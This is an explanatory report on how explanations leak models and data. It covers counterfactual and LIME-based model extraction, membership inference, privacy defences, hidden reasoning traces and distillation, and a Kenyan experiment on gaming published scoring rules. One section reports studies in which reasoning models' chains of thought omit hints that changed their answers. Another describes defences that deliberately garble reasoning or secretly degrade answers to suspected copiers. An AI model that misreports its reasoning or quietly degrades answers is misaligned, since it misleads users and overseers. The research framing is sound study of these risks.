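If the model is not linear, a copier can train a surrogate on the model's answers. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to do this with counterfactuals. They trained small neural networks on American census records (to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000), on COMPAS records and on Taiwanese credit card accounts. Acting as an outsider, they then sent each network up to 1,000 profiles and received a prediction and a counterfactual for each one. They trained the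 surrogate on both the profiles and the counterfactuals, and measured its fidelity as the share of unseen people for whom it gave the same answer as the original network.

| What the outsider knew about the census data | Fidelity after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|
| Real records from the same source | 94–95% |
| How common each value of each feature is | about 93% |
| Only the range of each feature | 84–86% |

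On the credit card data, an outsider with real records reached 97% fidelity after 100 queries and 98% after 1,000. Knowing the original network's architecture made little difference. Fidelity rose further when each query returned several counterfactuals.

Counterfactuals help partly because they balance the surrogate's training data. Most people in the census data earn $50,000 or less, so most queries return the same prediction. Each counterfactual has the opposite prediction to its starting point, so the training data contains equal numbers of both predictions, with many examples near the decision boundary.

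For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained another surrogate on predictions alone. Even with 8,059 queries, its fidelity on the census data was only 81%. This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of counterfactuals, because the surrogates trained on predictions alone may have learned almost nothing. The census surrogate was 76.06% accurate, and about 76% of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so a copy that gave everyone the same answer would have been just as accurate. On the credit card data, the equivalent surrogate was 77.86% accurate, and about 78% of the customers did not default. If both surrogates did learn almost nothing, a copy that always gives the more common answer would agree with the original networks 81% and 89% of the time, which makes fidelities of 93% and 98% less impressive. The outsider who knew only the ranges of the features did little better than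 such a copy.

### Recovering trees exactly

A copy with 98% fidelity still disagrees with the original model about one person in fifty. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, showed that an outsider can copy decision trees and random forests exactly. In a tree, the nearest counterfactual moves each feature it changes only as far as a threshold. For the example lender's refused applicant, those thresholds are an income of 40 and a debt of 10, two of the three numbers in the lender's rule. The method divides the applicants at each threshold it finds and examines each part separately until no part contains both approvals and refusals, at which point the copy is provably complete.

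For single trees, the method needed far fewer queries than the previous exact method, often by orders of magnitude. The older method also relied on the service to identify which endpoint of the tree each case had reached. Khouna and colleagues also recovered random forests trained on COMPAS data. Breiman had considered it hopeless to trace a forest's votes, so an outsider can evidently copy a model even if nobody can follow how it reaches its decisions. Larger forests took more queries, but the number of queries grew more slowly than forest size, probably because the trees overlap. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of each feature's number of thresholds, which is about a million for ten features with four thresholds each.

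The method requires a service that will find the nearest counterfactual within any region the outsider chooses. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that real services rarely offer this. A lender explaining a refusal has no reason to look for the nearest approval among people with an income between 40 and 60 and a debt above 10.

### Which parts of an explanation help a copier

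Magara and colleagues studied LIME and SHAP rather than counterfactuals. An earlier copying method, Autolycus, had used LIME and SHAP explanations to choose its next queries, but nobody had tested which part of an explanation helped. LIME ranks the features and gives the edges of the bin containing each of the applicant's values, such as "income between 30 and 45". Magara and colleagues varied the ranking and the bin edges one at a time, on six tabular datasets and five types of model.

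The rankings did not help overall. Choosing features at random gave slightly higher fidelity on average than following SHAP's ranking (by 0.2 percentage points) or LIME's (by 0.6), but both differences could be due to chance. The bin edges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average, and by as much as 41 points for a model that recommends crops. But LIME's default edges are the quartiles of its background data, so they describe the data rather than the model, and copiers who calculated edges from their own sample did just as well. The service's edges were clearly better, by about 5 points, only when the copier's sample lacked most of the classes the model distinguishes.

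Magara and colleagues developed a method called Cutpurse from these findings. It uses no explanations, yet on datasets with continuous features its fidelity was 6.9 points higher than that of Autolycus with full LIME explanations. A service that withheld the bin edges would therefore make its explanations less informative without stopping a capable copier. These results apply to LIME and SHAP with default settings, and to a copier who knows the model's type and sees its probabilities. They don't carry over to counterfactuals, because a counterfactual depends on the model's decision boundary, which nobody can calculate from the data alone.

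Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. They warn that more interpretability does not always mean more leakage, because the risk depends on whether an explanation contains the information an attacker needs. A single gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model. In one experiment they describe, a copy of a handwritten-digit classifier reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradients, while a copy trained on labels needed 1,000 queries. But smoothed or averaged gradients helped less on a harder image dataset, and LIME and SHAP scores for individual pixels gave copiers too little information.

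### Finding out who was in the training data

Explanations can also leak information about the people whose records trained the model. Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training cases, so the model's output changes little around them and their gradients are small. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) uses this in a test that guesses a record was in the training data when the numbers in its gradient vary little. Half of the records tested were from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

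The test beat guessing on shopping records with 600 features and on Texas hospital records with 6,170. It failed on census records and on diabetes patients' records, which have far fewer features. This may be because the shopping and Texas models did much better on their training cases than on new ones. The shopping model was right on 100% of its training cases but only 75% of new ones, and the Texas model on 98% and 52%. The census model was right on 85% of both, so its behaviour gave little sign of whose records it had been trained on. The test also failed on photographs, because gradients vary too much from one picture to another.

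LIME explanations did not help the attacker beat random guessing. This is only weak evidence that they are safe, because LIME is so slow that Shokri and colleagues had to use models trained on just 1,000 records. At that size, attacks using gradients also failed on the shopping data, though they still worked on the Texas data. Shokri and colleagues suspect that LIME explanations don't reveal membership because LIME's altered copies look unlike real records, so the explanations reflect how the model behaves far from its training data. If so, they protect privacy only because they describe the model poorly.

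Other explanations directly expose people in the training data by listing the records that most influenced a prediction. Unusual records tend to have the most influence, so people from minority groups face the greatest risk of exposure.

The distance between a person's data and their counterfactual can reveal whether they were a "member" of the model's training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) proposed guessing "member" when that distance is large. The attack needs only one counterfactual per person, which is realistic because applicants usually receive only one. Oksuz and colleagues report that, on the HELOC home-equity data, a refined version of the attack identified 5.13% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. At those rates, about 84% of the people flagged would be members if half of the candidates were, but only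 about 36% if one in ten were. On several models trained on census and diabetes data, the attack was close to random guessing.

An explanation can also reveal the data of the person who receives it, even if their record was never in the training data. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value for income is the weight on income multiplied by the gap between the applicant's income and the average. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can calculate the income from the SHAP value. Oksuz and colleagues describe researchers who reconstructed people's data from SHAP reports on commercial services, including Google's and Microsoft's, by using their own queries to learn how SHAP values relate to inputs. Lenders therefore need to protect such reports as carefully as they protect applications.

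### What the defences take from honest users

A service can limit how many queries each person makes and look for suspicious patterns. Limits barely affect an applicant who wants one explanation, but they obstruct anyone who wants to compare several routes to a loan or repeat LIME to see which features are stable. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that an outsider could send all the queries at once from many accounts and look like a group of ordinary customers. A lender that checks identities and explains only real applications is better protected, since 1,000 queries would take roughly 1,000 applicants. But limits work poorly against copiers who need few answers, and they can't stop anyone from copying a linear model with one exact answer or using one counterfactual to infer whether someone's record was in the training data.

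Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what an output can reveal about any one person in the training data. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one row and any set of outputs S,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S]

With ε = 1, changing one person's record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. A lower ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

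A lender can add the noise while training the model or while calculating explanations. Huang, Swoopes and colleagues tried both in *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023), using logistic regression on HELOC data. Private training reduced test accuracy from 85% to 56% at ε = 1 and to 53% at ε = 0.5, leaving the model almost useless. They trained it on only 5,000 records, and the loss might be smaller with more.

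Their other method leaves the model unchanged and adds noise to the predicted probability before calculating the counterfactual. With this noise, the simpler membership attack did no better than guessing. But at ε = 1, the average size of the noise is 1, as large as the full range of a probability. If an applicant has a predicted probability of 0.3 and needs 0.5, the noisy probability would be above 0.5 in 41% of cases, and the resulting advice would then move the applicant further from approval.

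This noise also does little to stop copying. It changes the length of the recommended step, and sometimes reverses it, but the changes to each feature stay in proportion to the model's weights. In the linear example, an outsider would still learn that the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. The weights are learned from the training data without any noise, so the privacy guarantee Huang and colleagues claim for this method does not appear to cover everything an answer reveals.

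Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, tested noise as a defence specifically against copying. They trained one neural network to predict whether Californian house prices were above the median, and another to generate counterfactuals. Without noise, copies agreed with the original network 70% of the time after 50 queries and 80% after 1,000. With the most noise in the generator, agreement ranged from 50% to 72%, and at 1,000 queries it was about 8 percentage points lower than without noise. But honest users lost nearly all the benefit of the explanations, because the average counterfactual raised the probability of the desired answer by only 0.055, compared with 0.488 without noise. On a dataset of brain recordings, adding noise to the training of the prediction model reduced its accuracy from 94% to 85%.

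Some defences against membership inference sacrifice much less of an explanation's usefulness. Oksuz and colleagues cite a study of 15 explanation methods for images, in which limiting extreme values, hiding parts of the explanation and adding noise reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%. The explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. The study did not measure copying, and these defences may do nothing to prevent it.

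Making counterfactuals less exact does not reliably prevent copying. In the linear example, a lender could recommend (1.9, 2.2), a point 0.5 beyond the boundary. This point lies in the same direction from (1, 1) as the exact answer, so it still reveals the boundary's slope, and an outsider who knows the margin can subtract it to locate the boundary. Otto and colleagues found that such margins roughly double the number of queries a copier needs. The margin also requires the applicant to move 1.5 units instead of 1, but gives them some protection if the lender updates its model.

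Khouna and colleagues found that surrogates trained on approximate counterfactuals from DiCE were more faithful to the original model than those trained on exact ones. They think this is because the approximate counterfactuals were more varied and did not all lie next to the decision boundary.

The choice of distance measure is the only defence here that has little downside for applicants. Measuring distance by adding up the changes keeps explanations short, and it means that copying a linear model with 23 features takes 24 answers instead of 1. This gives little protection to a service that answers anyone's queries, but it could help a lender that gives each applicant a single explanation.

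### Copying outside the laboratory

These experiments show what a copier could do, but they don't measure how often anyone copies a lender's model. Aïvodji, Khouna, Magara and their colleagues all attacked models they had trained themselves on public data. Oksuz and colleagues selected their 25 studies because each evaluates an attack, so the number of studies doesn't measure how common theft is. The tests on Google's and Microsoft's services came closer to real conditions, but those researchers reconstructed people's data rather than the models.

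Real cases would also be hard to count. An owner can give a model a watermark, a hidden pattern of answers that copies tend to inherit, and then look for it in a competitor's product. Aïvodji and colleagues note that this fails if the thief uses the copy only internally. A lender could use a stolen model for its own loan decisions without letting outsiders query it freely, so having no known cases would be weak evidence that copying is rare.

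A credit model is probably easiest to copy when a company sells predictions and explanations to anyone who pays, because a single customer can send thousands of profiles. A bank that explains one refusal to one applicant reveals much less, unless its model is very simple. Otto and colleagues point out that banking regulations favour linear models because they are transparent. The transparency that helps regulators check these models may also make them easier to copy.

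## Hidden reasoning in language models: withholding explanations to prevent copying

Many language models write out their working before they answer. Given a maths problem, a model may write pages of text, trying one method, correcting a mistake and starting again, before it gives a one-line answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. It looks like a ready-made explanation, and anyone can read it without studying the network's connections, as they would have to do with a weight-sparse transformer. But it also shows competitors how the model gets from question to answer, much as a counterfactual shows a copier where a credit model's boundary lies. Partly for that reason, the leading developers withhold it from their users.

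### From o1 to the end of 2026

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning. This means letting the model practise on problems and strengthening whatever led to good results. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the American maths olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-4o, an earlier model, solved 12%.

Users of OpenAI's o1 saw only a model-written summary of its reasoning. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives mainly a safety reason for this. OpenAI might one day read the raw reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating a user. This would work only if the model could write its reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI could not train that text to follow its policies or please users, and it did not want to show users text without such training. It also mentioned user experience and "competitive advantage". It admitted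 that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by training o1 to repeat any useful ideas in its answer.

By late 2026, OpenAI was explicitly citing copying as a concern. According to its developer documentation, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI still withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request. Customers can send earlier reasoning back in encrypted form so that the model can continue from it. As one of its "safeguards against distillation", OpenAI discards that reasoning if the conversation moves to a weaker model or another user.

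Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar policy. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Older Claude models return a summary by default, but newer ones, including Claude Fable 5.2, return one only if the customer asks. A different model writes the summary. Several recent models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, and the refusal carries the label "reasoning_extraction". According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 also return only the answer by default and add a summary on request.

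OpenAI makes an exception for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full text of the reasoning, but notes that the models OpenAI runs itself will not offer this for now.

### Learning from a teacher's reasoning

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, describe the usual procedure. The copier sends the teacher a list of questions, saves the responses, and adjusts the student to minimise

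loss = − Σ over responses i, Σ over tokens t, of log P(token t of response i | question i and the earlier tokens of response i)

P is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote. A token with P = 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with P = 0.9 adds only 0.11, so training pushes the student towards the teacher's text one token at a time.

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 5 pencils, and the question is how many remain. If the student is trained only on the answer, 91, it might learn to produce that number without learning any arithmetic. The reasoning "12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 5 = 91" also trains it on a multiplication and a subtraction that it can reuse in other problems. The student also learns to write such steps, so it doesn't have to produce the answer all at once.

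*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) measured how much a teacher model's reasoning helps a student model. Lù and Reddy had Gemini 3 Pro carry out tasks on websites, such as finding an order in a shop's records, and kept the 2,322 attempts that another run of the model judged successful. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on these attempts and tested it on 381 new tasks.

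| Student | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Before training | 31.0% |
| Trained on the teacher's actions only | 33.6% |
| Trained on actions and reasoning | 41.5% |
| The teacher itself | 51.2% |

Reasoning accounted for about three quarters of the student's improvement. Google does not release Gemini's raw reasoning, so the text that helped the student must have been either a summary or reasoning that the model wrote in its visible response. Hiding the raw reasoning therefore did not prevent this distillation. The copiers may not have wanted all of the raw reasoning anyway, since the teacher completed more tasks when Lù and Reddy told it to reason less.

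A copier who has only a model's answers can ask another model to write the reasoning for them. *TraceForge* (2026) trained student models on identical answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol but varied the source of the accompanying reasoning. A student scored 59% and 60% on two programming tests when the reasoning was in the style of its own model family, but 4% and 7% when it was generic. In another comparison, a student scored 4 and 7 points higher with reasoning in its family's style than with the teacher's own reasoning. Hiding a model's reasoning makes copying harder, but the hidden reasoning may not be the best training material.

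### Publishing reasoning that is hard to copy

Some researchers want to publish the reasoning but make it less useful to a student. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this while the teacher is writing. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random accordingly. The method also estimates, with the help of a stand-in student, how much each token would harm a copier's training. It then picks according to the score

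log P(token) + λ · harm(token)

If "so" has a probability of 0.6 and a harm of 0, and "thus" has a probability of 0.3 and a harm of 1, then setting λ = 1 raises the weight of "thus" to 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82, making it the more likely choice. A higher λ gives more protection but moves the text further from the teacher's normal output.

Much of the harm from a distillation defense falls on honest users. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) found that a setting that cut the student's accuracy by about 40% also cut the teacher's by about 20%. The paper treats 70% as the lowest teacher accuracy that is still useful. A drop to that level from the original 90% or so means about three times as many wrong answers.

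Protecting a model from being copied can garble its explanations even when its answers remain correct. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes protected models that reached the right answer after reasoning full of meaningless tokens and mixed languages. A developer who checked only the answers would miss this damage. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) also reports that stronger protection often makes answers less accurate and the text less natural.

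Ma and colleagues instead let the teacher finish its reasoning, then have a second model rewrite it to be less useful for training while keeping its meaning and the correct answer. Their best version reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%. It also raised the teacher's accuracy, by about 22% on one set of maths problems, because the second model corrected the teacher's mistakes. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter about 120 billion, so a developer protecting its strongest model could not expect the same gain in accuracy.

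*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tries to keep reasoning traces informative for readers. It cuts remarks the model addresses to itself and puts conclusions before the steps that support them. This weakened student models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on the rewritten traces, but Ma and colleagues consider the protection limited.

Copiers can try to get around these defences by paraphrasing the rewritten reasoning, but in Ma and colleagues' tests this made the students worse. Those tests covered only students that imitate text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such defences fail when the student goes on to practise on problems and learn from its own successes. The paper's tests of antidistillation sampling used very small models, with 0.5 billion parameters for the student and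 1.5 billion for the teacher.

A watermark degrades less of the explanation. Ma and colleagues hid an association between two phrases in 10% of the teacher's responses. Using 20 test questions, they detected the association in at least 99% of trials on students distilled from the teacher, and wrongly flagged other models in at most 2% of trials. This can help an owner prove copying afterwards, but doesn't prevent it.

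### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions, and extracted chains of thought. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

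The agencies write that DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The inconsistency does not disprove the wider accusation, but it makes the account of R1's training less reliable.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). The review supports the claim that distillation is widespread. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported using about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train one of Alibaba's models. OpenAI had launched o1, with its reasoning hidden, two months earlier.

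Distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in July 2026. According to a US official, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

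The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither claim is backed by a measurement. Settling the question would require training the same large model with and without the distilled data, as Lù and Reddy did with a small one. Their student model gained 10.5 points on the websites it had trained on and 18.2 on an unfamiliar business platform, but only 7.5 on longer tasks on that platform, where it still completed fewer than one in ten. These results show that distillation can greatly improve some skills, but not how much of a leading Chinese model's ability comes from it.

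Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open models. The two kinds of borrowing are not fully comparable, because the Chinese companies chose to release those models for others to use.

The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A legitimate customer who sends unusually many questions could then receive worse answers or misleading reasoning without knowing it.

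### What users and researchers lose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge customers for the full text of a model's reasoning, even if they return only a summary or nothing. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, the customer never sees about 95% of the output tokens they pay for. Willison called this frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published the day o1 came out.

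Users also lose a way to find mistakes. Someone who gets a wrong total from a spreadsheet task could search the full reasoning for the step where the model misread a column. Google recommends its summaries for this purpose, and Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas. But a second model writes the summary, and users can't compare it with the original text. Like someone with a LIME explanation and no measure of its fidelity, they can't tell how accurate it is.

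If a summary of a model's reasoning omits something that affected the answer, outside researchers can't tell whether the model left it out of its reasoning or the summariser dropped it. They can study the full reasoning of open models such as gpt-oss, but their findings may not apply to the stronger models that most people use.

Hiding a model's reasoning from users may keep it a more accurate record of how the model works, because if users could see it, the developer would have a reason to train the model to write reasoning that looks good. OpenAI's argument for hiding the reasoning depends on this point and on a condition the company stated in 2024, that the reasoning is "faithful and legible".

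### Whether the reasoning explains the answer

A direct test of faithfulness is to change something in the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions the change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using the hint in an average of only 25% of these cases across six kinds of hint, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

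These hints were artificial, and a model needs very little reasoning to copy an option from one. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar problem without hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and checked whether a model consistently gave the same yes or no answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. They found this in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on, although the same Claude model had done badly on the hint test. A low rate of contradictions doesn't show that the reasoning includes everything that influenced an answer, because a model can be consistently influenced by something it never mentions.

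Distillation may weaken the link between reasoning and answer. *EKLAV* (2026) compared student models that judged whether something was relevant to a query. Features of the written reasoning accounted for 14% of the uncertainty about a student's answer when the student had learned to imitate a teacher's reasoning, and 26% when it had trained without the teacher's reasoning. These correlations don't show whether the reasoning caused the answers, but they are consistent with the idea that a student can learn to imitate how its teacher writes without relying on what it writes itself.

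How much an unfaithful text matters depends on what the reader needs. Someone checking a proof or a calculation can verify each step even if the model didn't reach its answer that way, but can't do so when the developer hides the text. A refused loan applicant needs to know which facts led to the refusal. If a language model made the decision, even its full reasoning might leave out the fact that mattered, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's usually did with the hints.

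## Changing behaviour to suit a published rule: a field experiment in Kenya

An explanation that helps a competitor copy a model can also help applicants game it, so lenders usually keep their rules secret. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured the effect of disclosing such rules. They paid smartphone users in Kenya according to how they used their phones, and told some of them the payment rules. Their experiment builds on a theory called strategic classification.

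### A lender that expects people to hide debt

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as a game with two moves. The decision-maker chooses a rule, then applicants who know the rule change their data if they gain more from a better decision than they lose by making the change. The decision-maker wants to judge people by their original data, so it must anticipate these changes when choosing the rule.

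Suppose fifteen people apply to the example lender, all with incomes between 40 and 60, so that the debt limit of 10 decides each case. Their debts are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 15. Each applicant gains 2 units from approval and loses 1 for every thousand euros of debt they hide, for instance by moving it to a relative. If they are willing to go ahead when they only break even, they will hide up to two thousand euros of debt to get the loan.

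| Published debt limit | True debts of those approved | Wrong decisions | Who hides debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, if nobody reacted | 1 to 10 | 0 | Nobody |
| 10 | 1 to 12 | 2 | Applicants with 11 and 12 |
| 8 | 1 to 10 | 0 | Applicants with 9 and 10 |

Lowering the limit to 8 makes every decision correct again, but two people whom the lender always wanted to approve now have to spend 3 units in total on hiding debt. With a limit of 10, two people who shouldn't get the loan spend the same amount. If the applicant with a debt of 9 is too honest to hide any of it, the lender refuses them.

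Milli and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost to qualified people social burden. In the example, it rises from zero to an average of 0.3 units across the ten qualified applicants, and a lender that looks only at its accuracy won't notice the increase.

The lower limit works perfectly only because everyone faces the same cost. Suppose some applicants have relatives who help them hide debt at half the cost. They will hide up to 4, so a limit of 8 lets them in with debts of up to 12. A limit of 6 would keep out those who owe more than 10, but it would also shut out applicants without such relatives who owe 9 or 10, so no single limit is right for both groups. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) cites work by Hu and colleagues showing that classifiers can impose unequal costs of this kind.

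Finding a good rule that uses many features is much harder than moving one limit. Hardt and colleagues proved that no known algorithm can quickly find a near-optimal rule for every kind of cost. But they found an efficient method for costs that depend separately on where a person starts and where they end up, as the cost of hiding debt does here.

### Hiding debt and paying it off

Hiding debt is gaming, because it lowers the debt the lender measures but not the debt the applicant owes. Paying off debt lowers both, so it counts as improvement. If the applicants with debts of 11 and 12 paid off the excess, the lender would be right to approve them, and a limit of 8 would wrongly turn them away. The best limit therefore depends on whether applicants would hide their debt or pay it off.

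*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that some earlier models allowed only one of these responses, although a student who wants a university place can either cheat on an exam or work hard. Some responses are hard to classify. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) mentions applicants who retake an admissions test, switch schools or take easier classes to raise their average. Taking easier classes is probably gaming, but a student who retakes a test may learn something while preparing for it.

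*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies how the choice of rule affects where people put their effort. Suppose an hour of study raises a student's exam and homework marks by 2 points each, while an hour of copying from friends raises only the homework mark, by 3 points. If the exam counts for 20% of the grade and homework for the rest, an hour of copying adds 2.4 points to the grade and an hour of study only 2. If the exam counts for half, copying adds 1.5 points and study still adds 2. Any exam weight above one third makes study the better choice. A teacher who has chosen such a weight should publish it, since students who don't know it may copy.

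In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, people always work to raise their score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead models people who only want to pass, so a student who is sure of passing has no reason to study more, however much the exam counts. The people in this model also may not know the rule or how their efforts affect what it measures.

The lender could also check for gaming directly. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues that the field has neglected the risk of an audit. Suppose the lender investigates one applicant in four, and anyone caught hiding debt loses the loan and pays a penalty worth 6 units. The expected gain from hiding debt is then 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0, before counting the cost of hiding it, so applicants would have no reason to do it. The lender could keep its limit at 10, and someone who had paid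 off their debt would pass the audit.

### Paying people to use their phones like high earners

Audits don't help when the behaviour is real but no longer predicts what it used to. Many lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that score applicants partly by how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time of the experiment. If people who make many calls tend to repay, an applicant can make more calls to raise their score. The calls are genuine, but they don't make the applicant more likely to repay.

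Björkegren and colleagues built a similar app with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones. The app recorded more than 1,000 features, such as the number of texts sent and the battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people for appearing to have a certain characteristic, such as a high income. They knew each person's actual characteristics from a survey and from phone use in the first week.

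The researchers first recorded how participants used their phones without incentives. In later weeks, they paid participants for single behaviours at randomly chosen rates, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) per text sent. The number of texts sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people called during working hours.

From these responses, the researchers estimated how costly each behaviour is to change. In their model, changing a behaviour by an amount Δ costs ½cΔ², where c is higher for behaviours that are harder to change. If a rule pays β for each unit, a person gains most by choosing Δ = β/c. An ordinary linear rule minimises the average of

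(y − α − βx)²

where y is the payment the person should get, x is their usual behaviour and α is a fixed amount. The manipulation-resistant rule uses the behaviour expected after people react:

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

The table applies the model to the two rules for detecting high earners. Payments are in US cents per call or text, and the changes are for a typical participant in one week.

| Behaviour | Ordinary rule pays | Predicted change | Resistant rule pays | Predicted change |
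|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | +1.3 | 0.542 | +1.1 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −11.3 | −0.107 | −3.1 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | +1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0 | 0 | −0.121 | −2.1 |

The resistant rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are hard to change, and cuts the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters. It keeps some features that people can easily change, because they can still carry useful information. If everyone changed their texting by the same amount, the rule could correct for it by adjusting the fixed payment, but some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. The researchers estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

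In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a given characteristic. The researchers randomly varied the characteristic, the type of rule and whether participants saw it. Those who saw the rule got the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), people in focus groups had struggled with decimals, so the app showed a payment of 0.3 shillings per text as 3 shillings per 10 texts.

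### How much behaviour and accuracy changed

Participants who saw the ordinary rule for high earners averaged 13.7 more calls and 17.5 fewer texts a week than in weeks without incentives. The rule rewarded both changes. Those who knew only the goal made 4.7 fewer calls and sent 12.5 more texts, so they seem to have guessed wrong. None of these four changes is statistically significant, because phone use varies so much from week to week.

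Across all the characteristics, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction when participants saw the rule, compared with 38.5% when they didn't. Disclosure mostly stopped people from changing their behaviour in the wrong direction. The share of changes that were significant and in the rewarded direction rose only from 14.0% to 16.7%, while the share that were significant and in the wrong direction fell from 21.1% to 3.5%.

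Björkegren and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing what each person earned with what they should have earned given their true characteristic. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) across all characteristics.

| | Ordinary rule | Resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Switching from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed resistant one raised error by 9.3%, the study's main estimate of how much error transparency adds. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 1% to 18%, and it combines the effect of disclosure with the benefit of switching to a better rule. If a decision-maker already used the resistant rule in secret, disclosing it would raise its error by 11%.

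When participants saw the rules, the resistant rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), covered three characteristics and put the cost of transparency at 8% with the resistant rule and 23% with the ordinary one.

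The comparison may favour the resistant rule. According to the appendix, the researchers chose characteristics partly for which the two rules differed enough to compare, a criterion not in their original plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select cases where gaming matters more than usual.

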